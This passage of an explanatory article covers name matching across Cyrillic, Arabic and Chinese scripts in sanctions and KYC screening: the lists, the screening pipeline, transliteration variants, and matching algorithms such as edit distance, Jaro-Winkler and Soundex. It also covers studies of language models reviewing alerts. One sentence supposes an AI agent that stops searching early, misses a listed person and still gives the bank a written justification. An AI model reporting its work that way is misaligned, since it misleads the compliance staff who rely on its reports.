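# Name matching across scripts and transliterations in AI-driven sanctions and KYC screening

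## How name screening works and how it can go wrong

Sanctions screening compares names in a firm's records with official lists of people, organisations and ships that the law forbids or restricts dealings with. A bank screens names when someone applies for an account and again when it processes a payment. If a name looks enough like one on a list, the bank's software raises an alert, and someone has to work out whether the customer is the listed person or just has a similar name. If the bank misses a real match, a listed person can keep using the financial system. False alerts delay customers who have nothing to do with sanctions. Screening is hardest for names originally written in Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese script, because one such name can have several correct spellings in Latin letters.

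### The lists and what an entry contains

The main lists come from the United Nations, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* covers everyone under Security Council measures, which member states must implement. In March 2025 it had 684 individuals and 193 entities. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (the SDN list) and several others with different prohibitions. The EU publishes a consolidated list of financial sanctions. In Britain, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) publishes the UK Sanctions List, which has been the only source for British designations since a parallel list closed on 28 January 2026.

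The national lists are much longer than the UN's, and they overlap. For the experiment in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), a researcher at a Turkish bank, counted the people on the British and EU lists who had at least one date of birth and one name in Latin letters. The British list had 3,330 and the EU list had 3,773, which came to 5,296 different people after Huyut linked the duplicates. About seven in ten of the entries also had a name in another script.

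A sanctions list entry can include identifying details as well as names. The *Consolidated List Format Guide* (2022), written for a British list that has since closed, gives a sample entry for an invented Dr John Jack Smith. It includes his name in Latin and Arabic letters, two possible dates of birth a year apart, a passport number, an address and a scar above the right eye. It also lists a good-quality alias, "SMITHE, John", and a low-quality one, "JIMBO". The UN Security Council defines a good-quality alias as one that is enough to identify someone, and a low-quality alias as one that probably is not enough on its own. OFAC calls the second kind a weak alias. It warns that computer searches on weak aliases may produce a large volume of false hits, but keeps them on the list because they can help confirm a match that other information has already suggested. The FCDO's *Format guide for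 the UK Sanctions List* also distinguishes an alias, which is a substantively different name, from a "primary name variation", which is another spelling of the main name.

Many sanctions list entries have gaps. The UN list uses "na" for details the responsible committee has been unable to find, and a British entry may give only the year of birth. The primary name can also be one that the person would never give to a bank. In an entry that the United Nations (2019) amended, the primary name is "Sayf-Al Adl", and three of the four name fields are empty. His fuller name, Mohammed Salahaldin Abd El Halim Zidan, appears only as an alias. Software that compared customers with primary names alone would be unlikely to find him if he used the fuller name.

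### Who screens, and when

Many kinds of businesses and individuals must comply with sanctions, but banks and payment companies do most of the screening, and they handle too many names to do it by hand. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) say these firms automate because of high transaction volumes. The firms also screen people and organizations other than their customers. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, covers the owners behind a corporate customer, employees, suppliers, landlords and the recipients of company donations.

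The owners matter because, as *How to use the UK Sanctions List* explains, British sanctions also apply to unlisted entities that a listed person owns or controls. Comparing a company's own name with the list will never reveal this link. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reviewed 22 institutions before writing its *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024). The guidelines describe a firm that regularly screened its customers, their representatives and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own them), but not the companies in between. When the authorities listed a company that held most of a customer's shares, the firm did not notice that it had to freeze the customer's funds.

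Customer screening begins at onboarding, as part of the KYC checks on who the customer is. The firm has to repeat it because customers marry, move and appoint new directors, and governments add names to their sanctions lists. The update log on the FCDO's page *The UK Sanctions List* (2020) has about seventy entries between 28 January and 12 October 2026, one of them for 297 new designations under the Russia regime. The Wolfsberg Group says a firm may rescreen its customers daily when data change that often.

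Payment screening checks a payment message instead of a customer file. Software must compare the sender, the recipient, the banks in between and the free-text fields with the lists before the money leaves. Many people named in these messages are customers of another bank, so the screening bank may not have their date of birth or passport number. This makes a similar name harder to rule out than it would be for one of the bank's own customers.

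PEP checks often run on the same software as sanctions screening, and both are traditionally list-based, according to the National Law Review's *Wolfsberg Group Releases Guidance Negative News Screening*. But a PEP match has different consequences from a sanctions match. A minister or a senior judge is a PEP and may hold an account, though the bank looks more closely at where the money comes from. The first step with any alert is therefore to establish which list caused it. OFAC's advice on judging matches starts with this step, and OFAC gives no guidance on alerts unrelated to its own sanctions.

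### One customer's path through the chain

In this invented example, a sanctions list has an entry for a man named Abd al-Rahman Khayri. The entry gives the alternative spelling Abdulrahman Khairi, the name in Arabic script, a date of birth of 4 March 1971, a place of birth and a passport number. Another man applies for an account in Istanbul. His identity document gives his name as ABDURRAHMAN HAYRİ, an ordinary Turkish spelling of the listed name, and his date of birth as 3 April 1971.

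The software first cleans the names by converting them to lower case and removing accents and punctuation. The usual computer rule for lower case turns the Turkish capital İ into an i followed by a separate dot, which counts as an extra character unless another rule removes it. The hyphen in "al-Rahman" can disappear or become a space. Too little cleaning leaves two spellings of the same name different, which can cause a missed match, but too much can make two different surnames identical and trigger a false alert.

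The next step is candidate generation. A bank with a million customers and a list of ten thousand names would have ten billion pairs to compare, so many systems first run a fast search that picks a few list entries for each customer. If that search groups surnames by first letter, Hayri is under H and both listed spellings are under K. The software never compares them, so no alert appears and no reviewer sees the pair, however good the later steps are. A broader search avoids some of these misses but requires more comparisons and creates more chances of a false alert.

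If the entry makes it into the pool, the software gives the pair a match score. One common formula takes the number of characters that two strings share in the same order, doubles it and divides by the total number of characters in both. "Abdurrahman hayri" and "abdulrahman khairi" have 17 and 18 characters, counting the space, and share 15, so the score is 30/35, or 86 out of 100. Against the primary name, the customer scores 83 if the hyphen has been removed. If the hyphen has been replaced with a space and the software sorts words alphabetically before comparing them, as many programs do to handle changes in word order, "khayri" moves ahead of "rahman" and the score falls to 54. The spellings represent the same name in every comparison, but the formula measures only shared letters, so a stranger with a similar name can easily score higher than the listed person.

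The customer's score of 86 produces an alert if the threshold is 85, but not if it is 90. He scores that high only because the list includes the spelling variation. OFAC lets users of its search tool set the threshold with a slider and declines to recommend a value. A lower threshold catches more spellings of listed names but also flags more unrelated people. No threshold can separate namesakes, since an innocent man called Abdurrahman Hayri gets the same score as a listed man with that name.

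Listed people who score below the threshold are missed, just like those left out at candidate generation, and this can be the largest loss in the screening process. Huyut built 1,200 test customers from people on the British and EU lists, varied their names, and compared each one with every Latin-script name on the lists at a threshold of 85. The software found all 200 customers with an exact name but only 138 of the 200 with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name. In total, it missed 83 of the 1,200. Language models then reviewed the alerts, and each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the remaining listed people. At least in this test, most of the listed people who got through never triggered an alert.

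Our customer's alert goes to a level-1 analyst, who compares the customer's record with the full entry and either clears the alert or escalates it. Under the policy that Huyut wrote for the experiment, an analyst may clear an alert only on clear evidence, such as a date of birth that conflicts with every listed date or a name that is really a different name. A different nationality is not sufficient. Here the dates are 03/04/1971 and 04/03/1971. They differ only in the order of day and month, which does not count as a conflict under the policy, so the alert should go up to level 2. An analyst in a hurry could easily read the dates as different and clear the alert, and the missed match would then look like a properly completed review. Latvijas Banka describes a firm that loosened its matching without checking how many more alerts it would get; its staff could not keep up and closed alerts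 as false without properly investigating them. The opposite mistake is to escalate an alert on a customer who only shares a name with a listed person, and who then has to wait for an investigator.

At level 2, an investigator gathers more evidence. OFAC suggests obtaining documents such as a birth certificate or a driver's licence and comparing every detail in the entry with what the firm knows about the customer. If the customer's passport number is the listed one, the match is almost certain. If the passport number and the place of birth both differ, the investigator can probably clear the customer. Sparse entries are harder because they may give only a name and a year of birth to compare. The investigator can still clear a listed person or confirm a false match, and cannot check the decision with OFAC, which does not confirm matches or false alerts under guidance it revised in September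 2026.

If a match is true, US rules generally require the bank to freeze the property, unless an exemption or licence applies, and report this within ten business days. This also covers outgoing payments. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank that receives an instruction to pay a blocked person should block the funds. If the match is false, the bank opens the account or lets the payment continue. Many firms then put the customer on a whitelist, which suppresses the same alert in future. This spares an innocent person repeated checks, but it can also hide a later designation. Latvijas Banka found a firm that had left its whitelist out of regular screening and so might have missed a customer who was later added to a sanctions list.

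### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of true matches that a screen finds, and precision is the share of its reported matches that are true. The counts below are for the letter-comparison screen in Huyut's experiment and exclude 72 customers whose alerts had no clear right answer.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed persons | 1,117 | 83 | 1,200 |
| Other customers | 1,653 | 9,275 | 10,928 |

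Recall is 1,117 out of 1,200, or 93%. Precision is 1,117 out of the 2,770 customers with an alert, or 40%. A real bank should expect far lower precision, because about one in ten of Huyut's test customers was a listed person, a much higher share than among a real bank's customers. If a bank had ten listed persons among a million customers, and its screen wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would have about 1,000 false alerts and at most ten true ones.

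Reviewers can raise precision by clearing false alerts, but they cannot raise recall, since they see only the matches the screen flagged. Recall is also much harder to measure, because a bank can count false alerts in its case files but a missed match leaves no file. To estimate recall, testers have to enter names known to be on a list, usually with altered spellings, and check which ones the system flags.

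### Where a language model can fit in

A language model can do one step of this work or most of it. In its narrowest role, it scores pairs. Allen and Hatfield gave models two company names or two street addresses and asked for a score from 0 to 100, like the one a matching formula produces. The models took more than ten thousand times as long as the formulas, so Allen and Hatfield propose sending them only the uncertain pairs. A model can also clear alerts, which is the level-1 analyst's job. Huyut gave models a written policy, the customer's record and the full list entry, and they returned separate judgements on the name and date of birth, a decision and a reason. In both roles, the model sees only pairs that other software has picked, so it can't catch a match that the software missed. An agent that runs the whole check could do better here, because it can search the list itself and try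 "Khayri" when "Hayri" finds nothing. But it may not try that spelling, and if it stops searching too early, it will miss the match and still give the bank a written explanation for its decision.

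## Why one name has many spellings

Khayri and Hayri are two spellings of one Arabic surname, خيري. Its first letter sounds like the ch in "loch" and is usually written kh in English, ch in German and h in Turkish. Turkish also uses h for two other Arabic letters, so someone who sees only "Hayri" can't tell which of the three letters the original name began with. Names that move from another script into Latin often have several spellings, and a single spelling can come from several original names.

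Much of the variation comes from writing names by sound. *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), the passport standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), distinguishes transliteration from transcription. Transliteration replaces each letter with a fixed equivalent, so a reader who has the table can recover the original. Transcription records roughly how the name sounds, so the spelling depends on the reader's language as well as the name owner's. ICAO's example is the poet عمر خيام, written Omar Khayyam in English and Omar Chajjam in German. Most people call both methods transliteration, and a Latin spelling is rarely labeled with the method used.

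### Cyrillic names

Several official tables set out how to write an ordinary Russian name such as Юрий Щербаков in Latin letters. BGN/PCGN's *Russian Romanization (April 2019)* is the joint system of the American and British bodies for geographical names. Calvarin's *Systèmes français de romanisation* (2009), a paper for a United Nations expert group, gives the French rules. *Venäjän kielen siirtokirjoituksen erot* (2024), from the Finnish language-advice service Kielitoimiston ohjepankki, compares five systems because newsrooms often receive Russian names through a third language without the Cyrillic original, as banks often do too.

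| Standard or custom | Given name | Surname |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO passport table | IURII | SHCHERBAKOV |
| BGN/PCGN | Yuriy | Shcherbakov |
| United Nations, 1987 | Jurij | Ščerbakov |
| ISO 9 (library catalogues) | Ûrij | Ŝerbakov |
| German custom | Juri | Schtscherbakow |
| French custom | Iouri | Chtcherbakov |
| Swedish custom | Jurij | Sjtjerbakov |
| Finnish custom | Juri | Štšerbakov |

The letter Щ causes most of the trouble because it is written with one Latin letter in the ISO system and seven in German. Removing accents during data cleaning can make this worse by turning the ISO spelling of the surname into "Serbakov", which no longer shows the sh sound.

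The result also depends on the country. ICAO's table has exceptions for particular languages, so the Ukrainian form of the given name, Юрій, becomes YURII. The surname Гриценко is spelled the same in Russian and Ukrainian, but it becomes GRITSENKO under the Russian rules and HRYTSENKO under the Ukrainian ones. In Belarusian, Юрий Щербаков is Юрый Шчарбакоў, which ICAO's table converts to IURYI SHCHARBAKOU.

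Converting a name back from Latin to Cyrillic is harder, because different systems use the same Latin letters for different Russian ones. In the examples from Kielitoimiston ohjepankki, an initial Ch is ч in English (Chichagov), ш in French (Chichov, who would be Shishov in English) and х in Swedish (Charlamov, or Kharlamov in English). A program that assumes English spelling will rebuild the wrong name from the French or Swedish form. Even a program that uses the right table can't always recover the original, because ICAO gives E for the Russian letters е, ё and э, and I for both и and й. Some information is lost before conversion, because Russians generally leave the dots off ё, as BGN/PCGN notes. This is why the last Soviet leader is usually Gorbachev in English, although the final vowel in Russian is an o.

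People don't keep to the official tables either. The linguist Sakhno (2006), in *Nom propre en russe*, searched French-language websites for Gorbachev's surname and found 22 spellings. The usual French form, Gorbatchev, had 9,040 of roughly 11,100 hits, the English form had 1,430, and the half-German Gorbatschev had 304. For Yeltsin, 466 pages had "Elstine", which swaps the t and s of the French form and which no standard would produce. The proportions are only a rough guide, because these are twenty-year-old search-engine counts and a few of the Gorbachev hits were for a brand of vodka. But a matcher that used every official table would still have missed some of these spellings.

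Names can also change when transliterated back into Cyrillic. Many early Russian emigrants to France spelled Иванов as Ivanoff. According to Sakhno, Russians often convert this to Иванофф, as if it were a different surname.

Russia has changed its rules for writing passport names in Latin letters several times. Soviet passports used French-style spellings. Russia switched to an English-style system in 1997, to another in 2010, and to ICAO's table in 2013. A man who renewed his passport over those years could have been Iouri Chtcherbakov, then Yuriy Shcherbakov, and then Iurii Shcherbakov without changing his name. In 2010 citizens could apply to keep an old spelling, so two brothers could have different Latin spellings of the same surname.

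### Arabic names

Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels. The name محمد consists of four consonants, m-h-m-d, and whoever writes it in Latin letters has to supply the rest. ICAO lists sixteen spellings, from Muhammad to Mouhammed (two of them appear twice), and doubles the number to 32 because some countries end the name in t. For the longer name Abu Bakr Mohammed ibn Zakaria al-Razi, it also allows two spellings each for "ibn", "Zakaria" and "al". That makes 32 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 256 versions, without varying "Abu", "Bakr" or "Razi".

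عبد الرحمن is a compound of عبد (abd, "servant") and الرحمن (al-rahman, "the Merciful"), a name of God. Even the long second a in "Rahman" normally has no letter of its own. In formal Arabic, a short u links the two words and the l of the article al becomes an r before another r, so the whole name sounds like "abdurrahman".

"Abd al-Rahman" follows the Arabic writing and keeps the article as al. "Abdul Rahman" attaches the linking vowel and the article to the first word but does not show the change in sound from l to r. "Abdurrahman", the usual Turkish form, is written as it sounds, without spaces. "Abderrahmane", common in North Africa, follows French spelling habits. In Calvarin's table, the article is el, which becomes er in this name, and a final n is written -ne so that French readers pronounce it. The same name can therefore be one word, two, or three. A form that splits "Abdul Rahman"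 into a first name and a surname records the first name as "Abdul", which means "servant of the".

Governments have tried to reduce the variation. In 1967 a United Nations conference on geographical names recommended that Arab countries agree on one system for writing place names in Latin letters or, if they couldn't, use only two, one based on French and one on English. Calvarin recounts that a 1972 conference recommended a common system and a 1977 conference noted practical difficulties in applying it. People have more freedom with their own names. As Ellis explains in an article for the document-checking company Keesing, Arabic speakers can generally choose their own Latin spelling when they apply for a passport, so they end up with several over the years.

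ICAO's solution uses the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the passport page. ICAO's *Transliteration of Arabic Characters in MRTDs* argues against spelling by sound because it adds uncertainty and loses the original name. The passport standard instead recommends a strict letter-by-letter table. عبد الرحمن becomes EBD<ALRXHMN, where E stands for the Arabic letter ع, XH for ح and the angle bracket for a space. The result looks odd, but it doesn't depend on anyone's accent, and software can convert it back to Arabic.

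This only helps if the issuing country follows the recommendation and the bank uses the coded lines. The country can still print any spelling higher up the page. In one of ICAO's examples, the printed name is "Abdul Aziz bin Mithab" and the coded name is EBD<ALEZYZ<BN<MTEB. If one bank scans the code and another types in the printed name, they'll have very different records of the same customer. The code can also vary, because Arabic has an optional mark for a doubled consonant. The name Abbas becomes EBBAS if the clerk includes the mark and EBAS if not.

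### Chinese names

ICAO has no recommended transliteration table for Chinese characters. A character doesn't spell out its pronunciation, so the Latin form depends on which Chinese language the family speaks and where it registered the name. The surname 張 is Zhang in mainland China, which officially uses pinyin, a system based on Mandarin. In Taiwan it is usually Chang, from an older way of writing the same Mandarin sound. In Hong Kong it is Cheung, from Cantonese, and in Singapore it is often Teo, from Teochew or Hokkien. Zhang and Teo record different pronunciations, so a matcher can't get from one to the other by swapping letters and needs data linking the two. It also needs data linking 張 and 张, the traditional and simplified forms of the same character, because they have different Unicode codes.

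One spelling can also stand for several names. 张 and 章 are unrelated surnames that are both Zhang in pinyin. Passports leave out tone marks, but the marks wouldn't distinguish these two names because they have the same tone. Chang is even more ambiguous, because it can be 張 or 章 if the person comes from Taiwan and is also the pinyin for a third surname, 常.

More information can be lost when a name passes through another script before it is written in Latin letters. In Russian, the Chinese surname Zhang is Чжан and the surname Zhan (詹) is Чжань, which differs only by the soft sign (ь) at the end. Russian passports omit the soft sign from the Latin spelling, so both surnames become CHZHAN.

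### Letters that look the same

A French speaker who had seen Sakhno's surname in Cyrillic capitals, САХНО, once addressed him as "Monsieur Kakso". All five letters look like Latin ones, but three of them stand for different sounds. Computers treat such lookalikes as different letters because they compare the codes behind them, and a Cyrillic а has a different code from a Latin a. If a clerk types one of these lookalike letters with the wrong keyboard layout, the name looks correct on the screen but an exact comparison fails.

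Persian has a similar problem within the Arabic script. The Persian letters for k and y have different character codes from the Arabic ones, although readers treat them as the same letters. Under ICAO's table, the name Karim becomes KRYM when typed with Arabic letters (كريم) and XKKRXYAM when typed with Persian ones (کریم). ICAO also warns that, at the end of a word, the Persian y looks exactly like another Arabic letter, and advises designers of matching software to allow for this.

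Names in Latin letters can also have several passport spellings. ICAO lets countries write Ü as U, UE or UXX, so Müller can be MULLER, MUELLER or MUXXLLER.

### Which part is the surname

Software often compares surnames with surnames and given names with given names, which works only if everyone divides names the same way. ICAO lets the country that issues the passport decide how to divide the name. The main part can be the family name, the maiden name, the married name or, if the name doesn't divide, all of it. For al-Razi, ICAO gives two acceptable versions of the coded line, one starting with ALRAZY and the other with BN<ZKRYA<ALRAZY ("son of Zakaria al-Razi").

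Phrases such as "ibn Zakaria" are patronymics, which name the person's father. Russian has them too, between the given name and the surname, as in Yuri Ivanovich Shcherbakov. A sanctions list may include the patronymic even though a foreign bank's form has no field for it. Russian surnames also have feminine forms, so Yuri's sister would be Shcherbakova. Emigrant families may drop this ending, and Sakhno points out that a French telephone directory could list a Hélène Ivanoff next to an Elena Ivanova. A married woman may have her maiden name in one country's passport and her husband's surname in another's.

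Chinese names put the family name first, and people often reverse the order abroad, so Zhang Wei and Wei Zhang may be the same person. Some people have only one name. ICAO puts a single name in the main field and leaves the other empty, but many forms require two names. US visas use "FNU", for "first name unknown", as the first name, which a bank's software could easily treat as a real one.

Rules about punctuation and length also change how names appear. In the coded lines, a hyphen becomes a space and an apostrophe disappears, so Marie-Elise becomes two words and D'Artagnan becomes one. ICAO leaves out titles unless the issuing country considers them legally part of the name. The coded name in a passport booklet has room for 39 characters, so longer names must be shortened. In ICAO's example, the coded name of the medieval scholar Abdullah Muhammad ibn Umar ibn al-Husayn Fakhr al-Din al-Razi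 stops after "Fakhr", leaving out most of "Fakhr al-Din al-Razi", the name he is known by.

### Dates of birth from other calendars

Dates of birth can also change in conversion. ICAO requires passports to use the Gregorian calendar, so a country that records births in another calendar has to convert them. Abd al-Rahman Khayri, the invented listed man in the earlier example, was born on 4 March 1971. In the Iranian solar calendar, where the year begins in March, that is 13 Esfand 1349. Most of 1349 fell in 1970, so a clerk who knows only the year and adds the usual 621 will write 1970 instead of 1971.

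The Islamic lunar year is about eleven days shorter than the Gregorian year, so adding a fixed number of years doesn't reliably convert one to the other. Khayri's lunar birth year, 1391, ran from late February 1971 to the middle of February 1972. An authority that knew only this year could give the Gregorian birth year as either 1971 or 1972. Even a full lunar date may be converted to a Gregorian date that is a day off, because countries can disagree about when the new moon appeared and the month began.

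If a date is unknown, ICAO tells countries to print Xs for the missing parts and to leave them blank in the coded lines. Many databases won't accept a blank date, which gives clerks a reason to make one up. ICAO also lists a known fault in which a passport's coded date of birth differs from the printed one. If an analyst clears alerts because the dates of birth conflict, as Huyut's policy allowed, a conversion error could clear a listed person whose name had matched correctly.

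### The same name and the same person

Suppose an Algerian called Abderrahmane moves to Istanbul, becomes a Turkish citizen and gets a second passport as Abdurrahman. Both passports are genuine, and he hasn't tried to deceive anyone. The different spellings are poor evidence that the passports belong to two people. But both spellings are common, so an Abderrahmane and an Abdurrahman aren't necessarily the same man. Knowledge of scripts and spelling customs can establish that two strings may be the same name, but not that they belong to the same person.

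Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested this distinction on historical figures from the Mongol world, whose names survive in several languages and scripts. They gave five language models pairs of names and asked whether each pair referred to one person. In five of the pairs, the names were spelled identically but belonged to different people, such as two figures both written "Oghul Qaimish". Given only the names, the models got none of these 25 decisions right. When Chen and Zhang added a description of each figure from a historical source, including details such as dates, relatives and political setting, the models got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

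Five pairs is a very small sample, and the models may already have had information about these people. Still, two identical strings contain nothing to distinguish their owners, so a better model or spelling table wouldn't have solved the problem. In sanctions screening, secondary identifiers such as date of birth and passport number have to serve the same purpose as those historical descriptions. A matching name can even interfere with their use. When given only the descriptions, Qwen3-8B, a small model in the study, correctly separated ten pairs of people that it wrongly merged when also given their names.

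## How matching software compares names

Most name-matching methods are decades old and compare letters or rough codes for sounds. Newer ones use neural networks trained on text in many languages. Different methods fail on different names, so many systems combine several.

### Cleaning the text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in nearly every script, can represent the Š in Ščerbakov as one character or as a plain S followed by a separate accent. Both look the same, but an exact comparison treats them as different. Unicode normalisation converts every name to the same form. Many matchers choose the form with separate accents, delete the accents and convert the rest to lower case, which turns Ščerbakov into "scerbakov".

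Deleting accents is riskier in other scripts. In the separated form, the Cyrillic й becomes и plus an accent, so deleting accents turns Юрий into Юрии. It also turns ё into е, which helps. Normalisation doesn't merge the Arabic and Persian letters for k, the Latin and Cyrillic a, the Turkish dotless ı and i, or the surname forms 張 and 张. A matcher needs its own tables for all of these pairs.

### Edit distance

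Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of one-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Software finds it by filling in a grid. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other, then D(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- D(i, j−1) + 1, for an insertion
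- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two letters differ

The last cell of the grid holds the distance between the full names. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

Yuriy and Iurii, two official spellings of the same Russian name, differ by two substitutions in five letters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Yuriy and Yuliy are different Russian names, but they differ by only one letter and score higher, at 0.8. The formula counts every substitution equally, although y and i often stand for the same Russian letter and r and l don't. A single changed letter also lowers the score of a short surname more than that of a long one, by 1/2 for Li and 1/11 for Shcherbakov.

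Matchers also calculate similarity in different ways. The formula in the earlier example, which counted shared letters, scored Abdurrahman Hayri and Abdulrahman Khairi at 86, while the formula here scores them at 83. With a threshold of 85, only a program using the first formula would raise an alert, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

### Jaro-Winkler

Matthew Jaro and William Winkler developed their measure for matching census records. It counts a letter as matching if the other name has the same letter in roughly the same place, which means no further away than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. If m is the number of matching letters, a and b are the lengths of the names, and t is half the number of matching letters that are out of order, rounded down, then:

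Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

Here p is the number of identical letters at the start of both names, up to a maximum of four.

Shcherbakov and Shcherbatov are different surnames. They have 11 letters each and 10 matching letters in the same order, so their Jaro score is (10/11 + 10/11 + 1)/3, or 0.94. They also share their first four letters, which raises the final score to 0.96. Shcherbakov and its French spelling Chtcherbakov also have 10 matching letters, but two are out of order and the names start differently, so their score is only 0.88.

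The bonus for a shared beginning makes sense for typing errors, which are less common in the first letters of a name. With transliterated names, it often goes to the wrong pairs because the first letter often changes, as in Yuri/Iouri/Juri, Khayri/Hayri and Zhang/Chang.

### Codes for sounds

Phonetic codes are meant to be the same for names that sound alike. Soundex, which Robert Russell patented in 1918, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the following consonants into digits: 1 for b, f, p and v; 2 for c, g, j, k, q, s, x and z; 3 for d and t; 4 for l; 5 for m and n; and 6 for r. It skips vowels, h, w and y, and counts neighbouring letters with the same digit once, even with an h between them. It stops after three digits and fills any missing ones with zeros. Shcherbakov becomes S612 and Khairi becomes K600.

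These rules suit English names. Because the code keeps the first letter, Hayri (H600) doesn't match Khairi, which gets K600, the same code as Kerr and Kaur. Chtcherbakov (C326) doesn't match Shcherbakov for the same reason. Different Arabic names can also get the same code, because "Abdul" fills all of it. Abdulrahman, Abdulrahim, Abdulaziz and Abdullah are all A134, while Abdurrahman, another spelling of Abdulrahman, is A136.

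Double Metaphone, a later method by Lawrence Philips, has many more rules and can give a name two codes to allow for a second pronunciation. It includes a rule for the Chinese Zh and codes Zhang as JNK, but it codes Chang, the usual Taiwanese spelling of the same name, as XNK. In *Symphonym*, Gadd (2026) compared Double Metaphone with other methods on variant place names in Latin letters, with 21 candidates for each name. Double Metaphone ranked the right candidate first for 20% of the names, compared with 89% for edit distance. Gadd attributes Double Metaphone's low score to its English spelling rules.

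### Comparing names word by word

Methods that compare whole strings fail when a name is reversed. "Zhang Wei" and "Wei Zhang" have an edit similarity of 11 out of 100. Token sort puts the words (the "tokens") in each name in alphabetical order before measuring the edit distance, which raises the score to 100. But a different spelling can change the sorted order, as with Khayri earlier. Sorting reverses "Yuriy Shcherbakov" but not "Iurii Shcherbakov", so their similarity falls from 88 to 29.

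Token set separates the words that both names share from the words that only one has, compares several combinations and keeps the highest score. If every word of one name also appears in the other, the score is 100. Yuriy Shcherbakov therefore gets 100 against Yuriy Ivanovich Shcherbakov despite the missing patronymic, but a customer recorded only as "Mohammed Ali" also gets 100 against every listed person with both words in his name. The weighted ratio, one of the baselines in Allen and Hatfield, selects from methods like these according to the lengths of the strings, applies small penalties to some, and returns the highest score. Taking the highest of several scores finds more variants of a name, but it also makes false matches between different people more likely.

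Software can instead pair each word in one name with its closest counterpart in the other and average the scores. It then needs a rule for any words left over. The compliance software company Salv compares "Shehadeh Rafiq Deha" with "Shehadeh Rafik" as an example. The two instances of Shehadeh score 1, Rafiq and Rafik score 0.92, and Deha has no counterpart. If Deha counts as zero, the average is 0.64. If the software starts from the shorter name, it pairs only two words and the average is 0.96.

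A plain average gives every word the same weight, although sharing a rare name is better evidence of a match than sharing a common one. A standard solution is to weight each word by log(N/n), where N is the number of names in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose one name in 100 contains "Abdulrahman" and one in 10,000 contains "Khairi". With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 2 and 4. If Abdulrahman Khairi and Abdulrahman Khalil score 100 on the first word and 50 on the second, the plain average is 75 and the weighted average is 67.

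Giving generic words less weight is especially useful for comparing company names. OpenSanctions, which publishes a sanctions database and open-source screening software, explains how it does this in *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025). "Sparkles Business Corporation" and "Sporks Business Corporation" are 89% similar, but the score drops to 50% when the comparison focuses on "Sparkles" and "Sporks".

Rarity weighting has limits with people's names. An unusual spelling of a common name looks rare, so the word most likely to differ for harmless reasons can get the greatest weight. Two men called Zhang Wei still score 100, because both words match perfectly and weighting doesn't change the average of two perfect scores.

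### Scores for the worked names

The table compares the methods on variants of three names and on three pairs of different names. All names were scored in lower case without accents. The last column lists the name parts that share a Soundex code.

| Pair | Same name? | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler | Token sort | Same Soundex |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Yuriy Shcherbakov / Iurii Shcherbakov | Yes | 88 | 90 | 29 | Surname |
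| Yuriy Shcherbakov / Iouri Chtcherbakov | Yes | 72 | 82 | 72 | Neither |
| Yuriy Shcherbakov / Juri Schtscherbakow | Yes | 68 | 83 | 21 | Neither |
| Abdulrahman Khairi / Abdurrahman Hayri | Yes | 83 | 93 | 83 | Neither |
| Abdulrahman Khairi / Abderrahmane Khairi | Yes | 84 | 94 | 84 | Surname |
| Zhang Wei / Chang Wei | Yes | 89 | 93 | 0 | Given name |
| Zhang Wei / Wei Zhang | Yes | 11 | 41 | 100 | Both |
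| Zhang Wei / Cheung Wai | Yes | 60 | 76 | 10 | Given name |
| Yuriy Shcherbakov / Yuriy Shcherbatov | No | 94 | 98 | 94 | Given name |
| Abdulrahman Khairi / Abdulrahim Khairi | No | 83 | 94 | 83 | Both |
| Zhang Wei / Zhan Wei | No | 89 | 98 | 89 | Given name |

At a threshold of 85, edit similarity misses six of the eight true variants: the French and German spellings of Shcherbakov, both Arabic variants, Wei Zhang, and the Cantonese Cheung Wai. Jaro-Winkler finds the Arabic variants but misses the other four. Token sort finds only Wei Zhang.

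Edit similarity and token sort also flag Shcherbatov and Zhan, which are different surnames. Jaro-Winkler flags all three pairs of different names, and each scores at least as high as the best true variant. Soundex does no better. Apart from the reversed name, the only pair it matches on both parts is Abdulrahman and Abdulrahim, which are different names. These pairs are deliberately difficult, so the table can't be used to estimate a general error rate, but it does show that changing the threshold can't fix every mistake.

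### OFAC's search tool

According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's free public search uses Jaro-Winkler and Soundex. It scores the whole name against the full names on its lists using Jaro-Winkler. It also splits the name into parts, compares each part with the listed name parts using both methods, and combines the results into a second score. The tool displays the higher of the two scores. For Zhang Wei and Wei Zhang, the whole-name score would be 41, but both parts match exactly, so reversing the name should have little effect on the displayed score.

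In January 2021 OFAC added a third algorithm to Sanctions List Search and kept the original two. It doesn't name the new algorithm in *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), but advises anyone who had tested the old version to test again. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the tool's exact scores from the published description. In June 2026 OpenSanctions released an imitation based on OFAC's explanation and adjusted to match the live tool's behaviour.

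OFAC's search tool bases its score only on the name, so a date of birth that rules the customer out won't lower it. A score of 100 means the names are spelled the same, but they may belong to different people. A score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a true match. OFAC notes that the tool's score slider starts at 100, so a user who doesn't move it sees only exact matches. An empty result at that setting is weak evidence that someone isn't on the list. OFAC also says the tool is for individual users, not for automated systems that search continually.

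### Three ways to handle scripts

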